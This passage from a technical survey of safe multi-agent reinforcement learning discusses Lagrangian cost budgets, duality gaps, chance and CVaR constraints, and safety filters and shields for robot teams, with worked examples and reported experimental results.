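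Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots, with different agents controlling different body parts. In one task, several agents control the legs of an ant-like robot that must avoid marked danger areas. In another, two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. Over five random seeds per task, both algorithms started with unsafe policies and reduced costs to zero or almost zero. MACPO's costs fell more steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, and on the ant tasks it even beat MAPPO, its unconstrained counterpart. Neither algorithm outscored HAPPO, another unconstrained method, on any task.

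All three comparison methods ignored the costs, so their frequent violations are unsurprising. The two algorithms learned to respect budgets in these tasks, but the experiments did not test whether a multiplier does better than a well-chosen fixed penalty.

### The duality gap

Reversing the order of the maximum and the minimum is harmless only if both orders give the same value. The difference between them is the duality gap:

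$$\Delta=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)-\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The first part is the value at which the multiplier method aims, and the second is the best value of any permitted policy.

For a single agent that observes the full state, the gap is zero, for a reason Chen and colleagues recount. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The return and the cost are both weighted sums of these shares. An agent that may randomise can also achieve any average of two achievable sets of shares, so the achievable sets form a convex set. The order of the maximum and the minimum then does not matter, by a classical minimax theorem.

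A team with a product policy faces one more requirement. Because two agents draw their actions independently, their shares must satisfy

$$\nu(s,a_1,a_2)\,\nu(s)=\nu(s,a_1)\,\nu(s,a_2)$$

in every state. The products in this equation destroy convexity. They also make the problem much harder to compute. Both the single-agent constrained problem and the team problem without constraints have algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and joint actions. Chen and colleagues know of no such algorithm for a constrained team.

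In a small example, two robots each choose one of two zones at every step. They earn 1 if they choose the same zone and nothing otherwise, and each zone must receive half of all visits. If both robots see the same coin flip, they can both go to zone 1 on heads and zone 2 on tails. They then earn 1 at every step, and each zone gets half the visits.

Without the coin, let robot A choose zone 1 with probability $p$ and robot B with probability $q$. Equal visits require $p+q=1$, so the expected reward per step is

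$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=2p(1-p)\ \le\ \tfrac12 .$$

If the two robots must split their visits equally between the zones, the best they can do is each choose a zone at random, which scores 1/2. The multiplier method's target is still 1, because sending both robots to the same zone at every step scores highest whatever the multipliers are, and that score is 1 when the multipliers are zero. The gap is therefore 1/2, and no round of training produces a joint policy that splits the visits equally.

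The gap here equals what the team would gain by sharing a coin, and Chen and colleagues' argument extends this to any team whose agents observe the full state and choose by the current state alone. For any fixed multipliers, at least one of the best joint policies is deterministic and so needs no coin. The method's target is therefore the same with or without a coin. Since the gap is zero for a team that shares a coin, the target is the best value such a team can reach.

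Their own example has two agents that each choose action 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. One safety score counts the times both choose 0, the other the times both choose 1. With $\gamma=1/2$, each discounted total can be at most 2, and both scores must reach 1/8. The best product policy has each agent choose 0 with probability 1/4 (or 3/4, by symmetry), which gives a return of

$$2\cdot\tfrac1{16}+2\cdot\tfrac9{16}=\tfrac54 .$$

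With a coin, the team could always match and earn 2, so the gap is 3/4. When Chen and colleagues ran the multiplier method on this example, it switched back and forth between "both always choose 0" and "both always choose 1", each of which completely fails one of the two requirements.

They also derive a convergence bound that allows a remaining violation proportional to the gap. The bound counts each round's excess separately, so rounds under budget cannot offset rounds over it. This bound seems too strong even when the gap is zero. In the corridor, where A alone chooses its route, half of the late rounds exceed the budget by 0.01 however long training continues. A bound on the average over all rounds would fit both examples.

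Chen and colleagues propose an alternative algorithm that doesn't use multipliers. In each round, it checks the safety requirements in random order. If it finds one that the team misses by more than a set tolerance, the agents improve only their score on that requirement. Otherwise, they improve the reward. In the matching example, the algorithm settles near the optimum of 1/4 when the two agents' starting probabilities are not too different. With a small step size, it met both requirements after about 2,500 iterations.

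However, the alternative can fail in a second example, where the agents earn a reward only if both choose 0 and must match often enough to reach a safety score of 1.8 out of 2. The multiplier method finds the optimum in one round, but the alternative never gets above a score of 1 if the agents' initial probabilities of choosing 0 add up to exactly 1. That condition is very narrow, so the example proves that failure is possible but not how common it is. In general, the alternative's error depends on how poorly the sum of the agents' separate advantages approximates the advantage of their joint action.

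### A shared clock instead of a coin

The policies in Chen and colleagues' analysis depend only on the current state. In the two-zone game the state never changes, so each robot has to choose its zone with the same probabilities at every step. If the robots can count steps, both can go to zone 1 on odd steps and zone 2 on even ones. They then always meet, and in the long run each zone gets half of the visits.

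| What the two robots can use | Best reward per step with equal visits |
|---|---|
| Separate coins only | 1/2 |
| A shared coin | 1 |
| A shared clock, long-run average | 1 |

With discounting, earlier visits count for more, so at $\gamma=0.9$ strict alternation gives zone 1 a share of $1/(1+\gamma)$, or 52.6 per cent. The robots can correct this with a less regular timetable, since for any $\gamma$ of at least 1/2, some timetable gives each zone exactly half. Using the clock also closes the gap in Chen and colleagues' example. If both agents choose 1 at the fourth step and 0 at all others, the second safety score is $(1/2)^3=1/8$, exactly as required, and the team earns the full 2.

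Khan and Subramanian (2023) reach an apparently opposite result in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*. They claim a zero gap for cooperative teams whose members have different partial observations. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agents do not see the full state.) Their agents also randomise independently, but each can base its action on the time and on everything it has observed and done so far, so the team can count steps. The matching example does not contradict their theorem, because its gap exists only for policies that cannot count steps.

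The reconciliation is incomplete. If the two-zone game has a discount factor of 0.4, the first step carries 60 per cent of the total weight. If the robots are certain to meet at that step, one zone already has more than half of the visits, and later steps cannot correct this. If they are not certain to meet, they lose reward. The best permitted policy therefore earns less than 1 on average, while the multiplier method's target is still 1, so a gap remains even though the game appears to satisfy all the theorem's assumptions. The problem seems to be that the proof treats the independent mixtures of policies as a convex set. An average of two independent mixtures is generally correlated. For example, an equal mixture of "both in zone 1" and "both in zone 2" requires a shared coin flip, which the robots do not have.

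Discount factors in training are typically close to 1, so the value of 0.4 matters less than whether the network receives the time as an input. A policy based only on the robot's current surroundings cannot follow a timetable. Adding a step counter to the observations may recover much of what the team loses when the robots act independently. A list of random numbers stored on both robots before deployment would serve as a shared coin flip.

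### When the final policy breaks the budget

Even with a zero gap and the correct multipliers, training may produce a policy that exceeds the budget. In the two-zone game with a clock, the correct multipliers are zero. With these multipliers, the alternating timetable scores 1 per step, but so does "always both in zone 1", which leaves zone 2 unvisited. The right policy therefore ties for the best score with many wrong ones.

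Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, make this point for teams in general. An optimal policy must choose among equally good options in the right proportions, which are hard to determine. They expect the problem to be fairly harmless during learning, because the multipliers keep responding to violations. That is true of the average over training, as in the corridor, but the multipliers no longer correct for violations once the designer freezes the last policy and deploys it.

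One remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers after training and let the agents observe them. The team trains with many values of $\lambda$, so its policy becomes a function of both the observation and $\lambda$. This is called state augmentation because the multiplier becomes part of the state. After deployment, the policy stays fixed while the system continues to count costs and update $\lambda$. Robot A in the corridor would drive fast while the multiplier is at 40, take the long aisle when it reaches 60, and average the intended 0.01 collisions.

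In a team, the multiplier also acts as a common signal. Suppose that both zone robots see a multiplier that makes zone 1 less attractive whenever it has had more than its share of visits. Both then switch to zone 2 at the same moment, and return together once zone 2 has had more than its share, so they don't need a coin flip to coordinate. If each robot kept its own version of the multiplier, the two could switch at different times and end up in different zones. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* combines the method with consensus, a procedure in which agents exchange values with their neighbours until they agree.

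State augmentation requires the system to measure costs during deployment. An episode in the corridor contains at most one collision, so the multiplier changes only after robots have crashed. The method also doesn't remove the alternation, and it guarantees nothing about the next episode, in which A may well drive fast.

Changing multipliers also make learning harder, because the reward changes each time they do. A network that has learned the value of a state at $\lambda=40$ is wrong about it at $\lambda=60$. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that for a fixed joint policy the value is a straight-line function of the multiplier,

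$$V(s,\lambda)=V_R(s)-\lambda\,V_C(s),$$

where $V_R$ is the expected future reward and $V_C$ the expected future cost. They train two networks, one for each part, and combine the outputs with the current multiplier. An update of $\lambda$ then changes the estimate at once, without new data. In their simulations, this sped up convergence to a safe joint policy.

### What a satisfied budget limits

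Tabas and colleagues ask how safe a team is when it meets its budget. Their agents pursue individual goals under shared constraints, but the penalty term is the same as in a team with one reward, so their answer also applies to such teams. Their motivating example is a group of buildings that draw power through a common connection, where the voltage must stay within limits.

A budget on discounted cost limits an average over time in which early steps count more than later ones. Most of the weight falls within about the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight. A collision at step 500 counts only $0.99^{500}\approx0.0066$, so a budget of 0.02 permits three such collisions in every episode. A team can therefore meet the budget by postponing its collisions, if the task allows.

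The average also doesn't show how costs are distributed. Suppose the constraint function $g$ is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, as with a voltage measured relative to its limit. A system with $g = -1$ for 90 per cent of the weighted time and $g = +9$ for the rest averages zero, so it meets the budget despite being far outside the limit for a tenth of that time.

Tabas and colleagues change what the multiplier is attached to and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. To limit how often violations happen, they replace $g(s)$ in the penalty with

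$$\mathbf 1\{g(s)\ge\alpha\}-\delta .$$

The first part is 1 when the state exceeds the tolerance $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Since the average of such an indicator is a probability, keeping the average of the whole expression at or below zero means that

$$\Pr[g(s)\ge\alpha]\le\delta .$$

This is a chance constraint. It makes a difference for continuous quantities, such as voltage or the distance between robots. If the cost is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, the ordinary budget is already a chance constraint.

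The probability refers to a state drawn from the discounted distribution over time, not to the share of episodes with a violation. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 1 per cent allows roughly one bad step in every hundred, so every episode might contain a violation. The penalty by Jiang and colleagues applies to the total cost of an episode and so limits the share of bad episodes directly, though for a single agent.

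To limit how severe violations are, Tabas and colleagues use the penalty

$$\max\{g(s)-\alpha,\,0\}-\delta .$$

This controls the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of $g$ over the worst cases, for example the worst tenth. If the average of the penalty is at most zero, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\ \le\ \alpha+\frac{\delta}{1-\beta},$$

where $1-\beta$ is the fraction of cases that count as the worst. The proof uses a known formula, according to which the CVaR is the lowest value that $\alpha+\mathbb E[\max\{g-\alpha,0\}]/(1-\beta)$ takes for any choice of $\alpha$. Any particular $\alpha$ therefore gives an upper bound.

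If $g$ is the number of metres by which two robots come closer than they should, then with $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9$, the average intrusion in the worst tenth of the weighted time is at most 0.2 metres. The bound is tight only if $\alpha$ equals the threshold at which the worst tenth begins, which is unknown before training. Tabas and colleagues tune $\alpha$ and report that a nearly tight value was easy to find in their simulations.

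### Budgets of zero

A designer may want to allow no collisions, but multiplier training works poorly when the cost budget $d$ is set to 0.

One reason is that costs are never negative, so with a budget of zero, $\hat C-0$ in the update rule is never negative either, and the multiplier can never fall. Every collision during exploration raises it permanently, whereas with a budget of 0.01, a few rounds with costs below the budget would bring it back down. Suppose that random exploration alone causes collisions in 0.1 per cent of episodes. At the step size from the corridor example, the multiplier gains 2 points per round and reaches 2,000 after a thousand rounds, even though anything above 50 would have been enough to make A take the long aisle. It then affects learning in the same way as a very large fixed penalty.

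The theory also loses its grip. Let $\bar\pi$ be some joint policy that stays below the budget by a margin, and $J_{\max}$ the best return without any constraint. The optimal multiplier then satisfies

$$\lambda^{*}\ \le\ \frac{J_{\max}-J(\bar\pi)}{d-C(\bar\pi)} .$$

This follows because the method's target value is at most $J_{\max}$ and at least $L(\bar\pi,\lambda^{*})$. Khan and Subramanian use a bound of this kind to restrict the search for multipliers, and Chen and colleagues set their cap $\lambda_{\max}$ in a similar way. In the corridor with a budget of 0.01, the long aisle gives a bound of $1/0.01=100$, while the true value is 50. The denominator shrinks with the budget, and at a budget of zero there is no bound because no policy has any margin.

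A small positive budget avoids both problems but permits some collisions. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the multiplier with a target for the return. Their algorithm, Def-MARL, uses what optimisation theory calls the epigraph form. Let $H(\pi)$ be the worst value that the constraint function takes at any time, so that a joint policy is safe if $H(\pi)\le0$. For a target return $z$, the team trains to minimise

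$$\max\{\,H(\pi),\ z-J(\pi)\,\},$$

which is the larger of its safety shortfall and its return shortfall. If the minimum is zero or less, some safe policy reaches the target. An outer search then looks for the highest target for which this holds. (The paper itself works with a task cost to be minimised, so its signs are reversed.)

In the corridor, suppose the long aisle always keeps the robots 1 metre further apart than necessary, slow driving leaves 0.2 metres to spare, and fast driving brings them 0.3 metres too close. For a target of 1 point, the smallest shortfall is 0.3, from fast driving. This is above zero, so the target is too high. For a target of 0.4, slow driving has a shortfall of zero. For any higher target, every route falls short. The search therefore ends at 0.4 with slow driving, the route that no fixed penalty could select. The formula can compare metres with points because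 the search depends only on whether the result is above zero.

No term in this training objective grows without limit, which is the main advantage over a multiplier with a budget of zero. The policy takes $z$ as an input, so one network can learn the behaviour for a range of targets. Zhang and colleagues prove that each agent can do its part of the outer search alone, so execution does not need a central controller. They tested Def-MARL on eight tasks in two simulators and report that it satisfied the safety constraints, trained stably and had the best overall performance of the methods they compared. They also flew it on small quadcopters.

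The requirement $H(\pi)\le0$ must hold in every state, but each agent chooses its target using a learned estimate of $H$. If the estimate is too low in an unfamiliar situation, the agent picks a target that no safe policy can reach, and the policy for that target may lead to a collision.

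## Blocking forbidden actions with filters and shields

A safety filter can stop a particular action, whereas a cost budget only changes what the agents learn. The filter makes the rule a hard constraint on every action, provided that a permitted action exists.

### From the proposed action to the permitted one

At every step, the policy proposes an action and the filter checks it against the rules. A permitted proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter finds the permitted action closest to the proposal, and the robot carries out that one. For a team with continuous actions, such as speeds, the filter solves

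$$\min_{\mathbf a}\ \|\mathbf a-\mathbf a_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf a\in A_{\text{ok}}(s).$$

Many filters define the permitted set with a control barrier function. This is a quantity $h(s)$ that is positive while the robots have distance to spare and reaches zero at the minimum distance. The filter permits only actions for which

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robots are to the limit, the more slowly they may approach it, so they never cross it.

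Suppose that robots A and B drive towards each other with 2 metres to spare, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. Their speeds may then add up to at most 1 metre per second. If A proposes 1.5 metres per second and B proposes 0.5, their total is 1 metre per second over the limit. The nearest permitted pair of speeds reduces each robot's speed by half of the excess, so A drives at 1 metre per second and B stops.

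This calculation needs both robots' positions and proposed actions. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025), each robot solves the same two-robot problem and carries out its own part of the solution. If the other robot does not cooperate, the filter assumes the worst action that robot could take. A filter for the whole team has to cover every pair of robots, which means 3 pairs for three robots and 190 for twenty. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that filtering took 0.3 milliseconds per step for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time between commands.

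### Deterministic and probabilistic shields

Researchers often use the word "shield" for a filter that works on discrete actions, such as "enter" and "wait". A deterministic shield rejects every action that could lead to a violation of a formally stated rule. To compute one, the designer needs a model of how actions change the parts of the state that matter to the rule. With this model, the designer can work out how early the shield has to block entry into the corridor.

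A central shield, which covers all joint actions, grows quickly with the number of agents. *Factored* shields each guard one part of the state space, regardless of the number of agents. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), factored shields prevented all collisions on four grid maps, and the agents learned policies about as good as those learned under a central shield. Factored shields also prevented all collisions during 20,000 training episodes in two other examples. In one of these, agents without a shield earned more reward but collided more. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a later variant that reduces communication by merging an agent's shield with those of nearby agents.

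A probabilistic logic shield doesn't reject actions outright. It makes each action less likely in proportion to its risk:

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)}\;\pi(a\mid s).$$

The denominator, the policy's average probability of being safe, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extends this method from one agent to several. The designer writes the rules as a logic program, which combines them with sensor readings to estimate $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$. The program needs only the facts that bear on safety, not a full model of the environment.

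This shield gives a weaker guarantee because it removes an action completely only when the action's estimated safety is exactly zero. Suppose A would enter the corridor with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise wait, and entering is safe 95 per cent of the time. The shield lowers the probability of entering to 89.5 per cent. Even if entering were safe only 20 per cent of the time, A would still enter in 64 per cent of cases. Chatterji and Acar prove that each agent's expected safety is at least as high with the shield as without it, but state that this does not make every step safe. Training also penalises unsafe probabilities, which can change the underlying policy further over time.

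One set of experiments used shields to steer agents towards cooperation. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters earn most if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets a penalty. Agents without a shield hunted hares and earned 2 points per step. With a shield that ruled out hunting hares, they earned 4. The designer had to know in advance that hunting the stag together was best. "Safe" here also means complying with a programmed norm, so the experiment is weak evidence about preventing accidents.

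### When no action is permitted

Suppose robot C is inside the corridor while A approaches from the left and B from the right, both too fast to stop in time. C has to move right at 0.3 metres per second or more to keep its distance from A, but left at 0.2 or more to keep its distance from B. No velocity satisfies both rules, so the filter's optimisation problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

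Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, make the problem solvable in every state by letting the filter loosen each rule at a price:

$$\min_{\mathbf a,\,\epsilon}\ \|\mathbf a-\mathbf a_{\text{prop}}\|^2+\rho\sum_j\epsilon_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j(s)+g_j(s)^{\top}\mathbf a\le C_j+\epsilon_j,\quad \epsilon_j\ge0 .$$

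Here $c_j$ measures how close the team is to breaking rule $j$, $C_j$ is the limit, and $g_j$ describes how the actions change $c_j$ in the next step. The slack $\epsilon_j$ is the amount by which the filter loosens the rule, and it can be as large as necessary, so a solution always exists.

When a permitted action is available, the relaxed filter gives the same solution as the strict one if the penalty weight $\rho$ is higher than the largest multiplier, as with the penalty for exceeding a budget. For example, if a robot proposes 1.5 metres per second and the limit is 0.5, any $\rho$ above 2 keeps it to the limit. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1,000 without calculating the threshold.

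For robot C, every speed between 0.2 to the left and 0.3 to the right needs the same total slack of 0.5. The filter therefore picks the speed in this range closest to C's proposal. If C proposes to drive right at full speed, the filter picks 0.3 to the right, which satisfies the rule about A and violates the rule about B by the full 0.5. Gadipudi and colleagues use the squared slack for robots that control their acceleration. Squaring the slack would split C's violation almost evenly between the two rules, but it also allows a small violation in some states where a permitted action exists.

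Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compared the relaxed ("soft") filter with the original ("hard") one and with no filter. All three versions used MADDPG, a learning algorithm with a central critic and a separate policy network for each agent. Three simulated agents had to reach their own targets without colliding. Each agent's own reward included a deduction for collisions, so the "unconstrained" agents also trained with a soft penalty. The filters learned $g_j$ from random movements, so they needed no physical model in advance, but they predicted only one step ahead.

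Under normal conditions, agents using either filter never collided. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then made the task harder by either starting episodes in unsafe states or disturbing the agents at random after each step. Each version trained for 8,000 episodes with ten random seeds.

| Condition | Filter | Total reward in training | Collisions in training | Collisions in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
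| Unsafe start | None | −94.5 | 174,267 | 1,387 |
| | Hard | −84.1 | 27,210 | 137 |
| | Soft | −136.4 | 3,977 | 53 |
| Disturbance | None | −92.0 | 194,844 | 1,500 |
| | Hard | −89.7 | 112,190 | 678 |
| | Soft | −86.5 | 3,899 | 41 |

With disturbances, the hard filter still had 58 per cent as many training collisions as no filter, while the soft filter had 2 per cent as many. The problem that the hard filter has to solve had no solution at some point in 56.7 per cent of the episodes with disturbances and in 20.9 per cent of those with unsafe starts. The filter could not correct the agents' proposed actions at those points, which were when they most needed correcting. A fallback, such as braking whenever no solution exists, might have narrowed the gap between the two filters, but the experiment did not include a hard filter with one.

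Sheebaelhamd and colleagues report that the filters did not impair learning. That fits the results with disturbances, where the rewards are too close to tell apart. But after unsafe starts, agents with the soft filter earned about 42 points less reward than unfiltered agents, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

Raising the slack penalty $\rho$ cannot overcome physical limits. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, whatever the penalty. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, identify a part of the slack that comes from limited braking and remains however large the penalty is. They calculate an upper bound on the slack and enlarge the safety margin to compensate.

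### When the permitted action is to stand still

A filter can also keep a team safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose A and B meet head-on in the corridor at the minimum distance, and both propose to drive on at 1 metre per second. The nearest permitted action is for both to stop. At the next step they make the same proposals and stop again. This deadlock can last until the episode ends.

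Unequal proposals can break the deadlock. If A proposes 1 metre per second and B proposes 0.5, the nearest permitted pair has A driving forward at 0.25 and B reversing at 0.25. The robot that proposes the higher speed gets the right of way. Training can therefore favour proposing full speed, and if both robots learn to do so, they are stuck again.

Rostomyan and colleagues build the asymmetry into the filter. Their "yielding matrix" encodes how the robots influence each other and lets the designer express preferences about who gives way without fixing a strict order. They derive conditions on this matrix and on the robots' ordinary controller that rule out deadlock. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator to detect when robots need help out of a deadlock, then combines deadlock resolution with collision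 avoidance and the task. Gadipudi and colleagues add a sideways movement in a reference controller. Sideways movement helps in open space but not in a corridor one robot wide.

The policy can also learn to avoid such meetings. Choudhary (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots*, gives an agent information about its neighbours' safety models, so that it disturbs their paths less and the team performs its task better.

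### Why safe pairs can form an unsafe group

Choi and colleagues address conflicts between rules before they reach the filter. For two agents $i$ and $j$ in relative state $s_{ij}$, they compute the closest the two will ever come if both do their best to stay apart:

$$V(s_{ij})=\max_{\mathbf a_i,\mathbf a_j}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \text{distance}_{ij}(t).$$

The pair can avoid a violation if $V$ is at least the required distance $r_{\text{safety}}$. With three agents, a violation can be unavoidable even when every pair passes this test, because the manoeuvre that saves agent 1 from agent 2 may take it towards agent 3. Control engineers call such a state a leaky corner. Choi and colleagues show one with three simulated air taxis, which come too close although all of them try to evade. Air taxis are especially exposed to this problem because they cannot stop in mid-air, and in the simulation they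 must fly at 60 knots or more.

Finding the leaky corners exactly would require a calculation over the states of all the agents together, which quickly becomes too expensive. Choi and colleagues instead use pairwise calculations to find a region that is free of conflicts. They define a second value, $V_{\text{worst}}$, for the case where the other agent does its worst. Agent $i$ has no conflicting rules if two conditions hold:

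1. $V\ge r_{\text{safety}}$ for every neighbour.
2. $V_{\text{worst}}<r_{\text{safety}}$ for at most one neighbour.

Agent $i$ can then coordinate with that one neighbour. All the others are far enough away to avoid $i$ on their own, whatever $i$ does. But the argument covers only agent $i$'s interactions with its neighbours, whose evasive manoeuvres may still conflict with one another.

Choi and colleagues turn the second condition into a distance so that they don't have to check every pair at every step. The conflict range $r_{\text{conflict}}$ is the smallest distance beyond which $V_{\text{worst}}$ is at least $r_{\text{safety}}$ in every relative state. For their small drones, the safety distance is 0.5 metres and the conflict range is 1 metre. An agent should have at most one neighbour within this range.

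### A penalty for crowding

The resulting system has three layers. The policy learns to avoid crowds, a selection step finds the neighbour with the most urgent collision risk, and the filter corrects the action for that pair. During training, an agent with more than one neighbour in the conflict range pays

$$\sum_{j:\,d_{ij}<r_{\text{conflict}}}(r_{\text{conflict}}-d_{ij})\,\max\{0,\,-\mathbf p_{ij}\cdot\mathbf v_{ij}\},$$

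where $d_{ij}$ is the distance, $\mathbf p_{ij}$ the relative position and $\mathbf v_{ij}$ the relative velocity. The last factor is positive only for neighbours that are getting closer. If two drones approach head-on at 0.5 metres per second from distances of 0.8 and 0.6 metres, the penalty is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2. If either drone is absent, the penalty is zero.

Choi and colleagues penalise crowding instead of violations because the filter can already handle a close encounter between two agents. Penalising violations directly would also discourage these encounters, and in the researchers' view it often makes agents too cautious. The crowding penalty is soft, so crowds can still form.

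Training starts without a filter. Halfway through, the filter switches on, and the required safety distance grows from zero to its full value. This gives the agents time to learn the task before the filter restricts them, but it also lets them collide during training.

Choi and colleagues compared nine training methods in simulated drone flights, with 100 episodes per scenario. The table shows five of the methods. The plain penalty applies when a drone comes closer than the safety distance, and the correction penalty is based on the size of the filter's correction. Each drone had three waypoints. The conflict rate is the share of the recorded data in which several agents were inside the conflict range.

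| Training | Waypoints, six drones | Conflict rate | Waypoints, three drones | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% | 2.14 | 16.2% |
| Filter, no penalty | 2.33 | 16.9% | 2.78 | 11.8% |
| Filter, plain penalty | 2.27 | 17.0% | 2.42 | 15.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty | 1.74 | 6.9% | 2.20 | 8.6% |
| Filter, crowding penalty | 2.42 | 15.1% | 2.71 | 10.8% |

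All the drones flew with the filter on and none broke the safety distance in either scenario, so the comparison concerns efficiency and the risk of conflicts. Much of the improvement came from training with the filter. With six drones, the crowding penalty gave the best result, but it beat training without a penalty by only 0.09 waypoints, with a reported spread of about 0.2 for each method. With three drones, training without a penalty did slightly better. The plain penalty reduced the number of waypoints in both scenarios.

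Choi and colleagues also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints to their landing sites. The flight took 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a busy waypoint, so the drone had to make a second pass. This single comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't show its usual size.

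The air taxi simulations were harder. Eight routes merged into a single corridor in one scenario, and two corridors crossed in the other. The table gives averages over 25 episodes. The near-collision rate is the share of recorded data in which two aircraft were closer than the safety distance.

| Scenario | Training | Travel time (s) | Near-collisions | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter, no penalty | 675.6 | 0.055% | 2.4% |
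| | Filter, no penalty | 617.9 | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| | Filter, crowding penalty | 450.5 | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987.4 | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| | Filter, no penalty | 780.5 | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| | Filter, crowding penalty | 660.8 | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The crowding penalty mattered more here than it did for the drones. It cut travel time in both scenarios and, at the crossing, more than halved near-collisions compared with training with the filter alone. Near-collisions still occurred, so the layered system did not enforce the rule in every state. In the merging scenario, the layered system also had a higher conflict rate than the policy trained without a filter or penalty.

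At the crossing, training with the filter but no penalty led to more than twice as many near-collisions as training with neither. The agents may have learned to leave close encounters to the filter, which handles only the most urgent pair.

### Do agents come to rely on the filter?

Gadipudi and colleagues tested this reliance by removing the filter after training. They had trained three agents with the filter in place, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, and no penalty for the filter's corrections. Without the filter, the agents collided in 98 per cent of episodes.

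They give two reasons. First, the filter turns many different proposals into the same movement. If the limit is 1 metre per second, A drives at that speed and earns the same reward whether it proposes 1.5 or 5, so training doesn't teach A to propose a safe speed. Second, the filter keeps the team out of near-collisions, so the agents get no practice at escaping them.

Penalizing agents when the filter corrects their actions gives them a reason to propose safe ones. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested such a penalty on a single simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. For each correction, they subtracted its squared size times a weight from the reward.

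| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At the two lower weights, the drone could hardly do its task without the filter. At the higher weights, it performed equally well with or without the filter, but it still broke some of its limits without it. Higher weights also made the flight smoother, because the filter corrected the policy's actions less often. With the filter on, the drone earned its best return at a weight of 1, where it still depended heavily on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter on even after training with a correction penalty.

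There is less reason to penalise corrections if the filter stays on in deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not lower the performance that the filtered policy can eventually reach. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections because they affect the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a single-agent study of a drifting car, found that corrections became rarer during training. But the equivalence result in *FAITH* assumes a perfect filter, and a team filter that handles one pair of agents at a time can fail in a "leaky corner", where each pair's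 conflict can be resolved separately but not all of them together.

Correction penalties have also reduced task performance in teams. In the six-drone scenario of Choi and colleagues, a correction penalty cut the conflict rate from 16.9 to 6.9 per cent but reduced the waypoints reached from 2.33 to 1.74. Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL, which combines a correction penalty with a reward term for respecting the barrier condition. With three agents and four obstacles, it lowered the collision rate without a filter from 98 to 44 per cent, but only 11 per cent of the agents reached their goals, compared with all of them under plain SAC. They attribute this to the barrier term, because every route through a crowded crossing comes close to something, but the test does not separate its effect from that of the correction penalty.

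Their own remedy is to train the policy to imitate the filter. They generate artificial states in which agents are about to collide, compute the filter's action for each one, and train the policy to match it, so no agent has to carry out a dangerous action. The policy also learns from the task reward, using only the safe actions that the agents carried out. In the same test with three agents and four obstacles, the resulting policy, run without the filter, had no collisions, and 93 per cent of the agents reached their goals. Across all the training scenes, policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 episodes.

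Most of the safety comes from the imitation. The policy that learned only from safe actions, without imitation, collided in 8 per cent of episodes with three agents and in every episode with sixteen. Adding imitation reduced the rate for sixteen agents to 7 per cent. Imitation without any task reward reduced it to 2 per cent, but fewer agents reached their goals.

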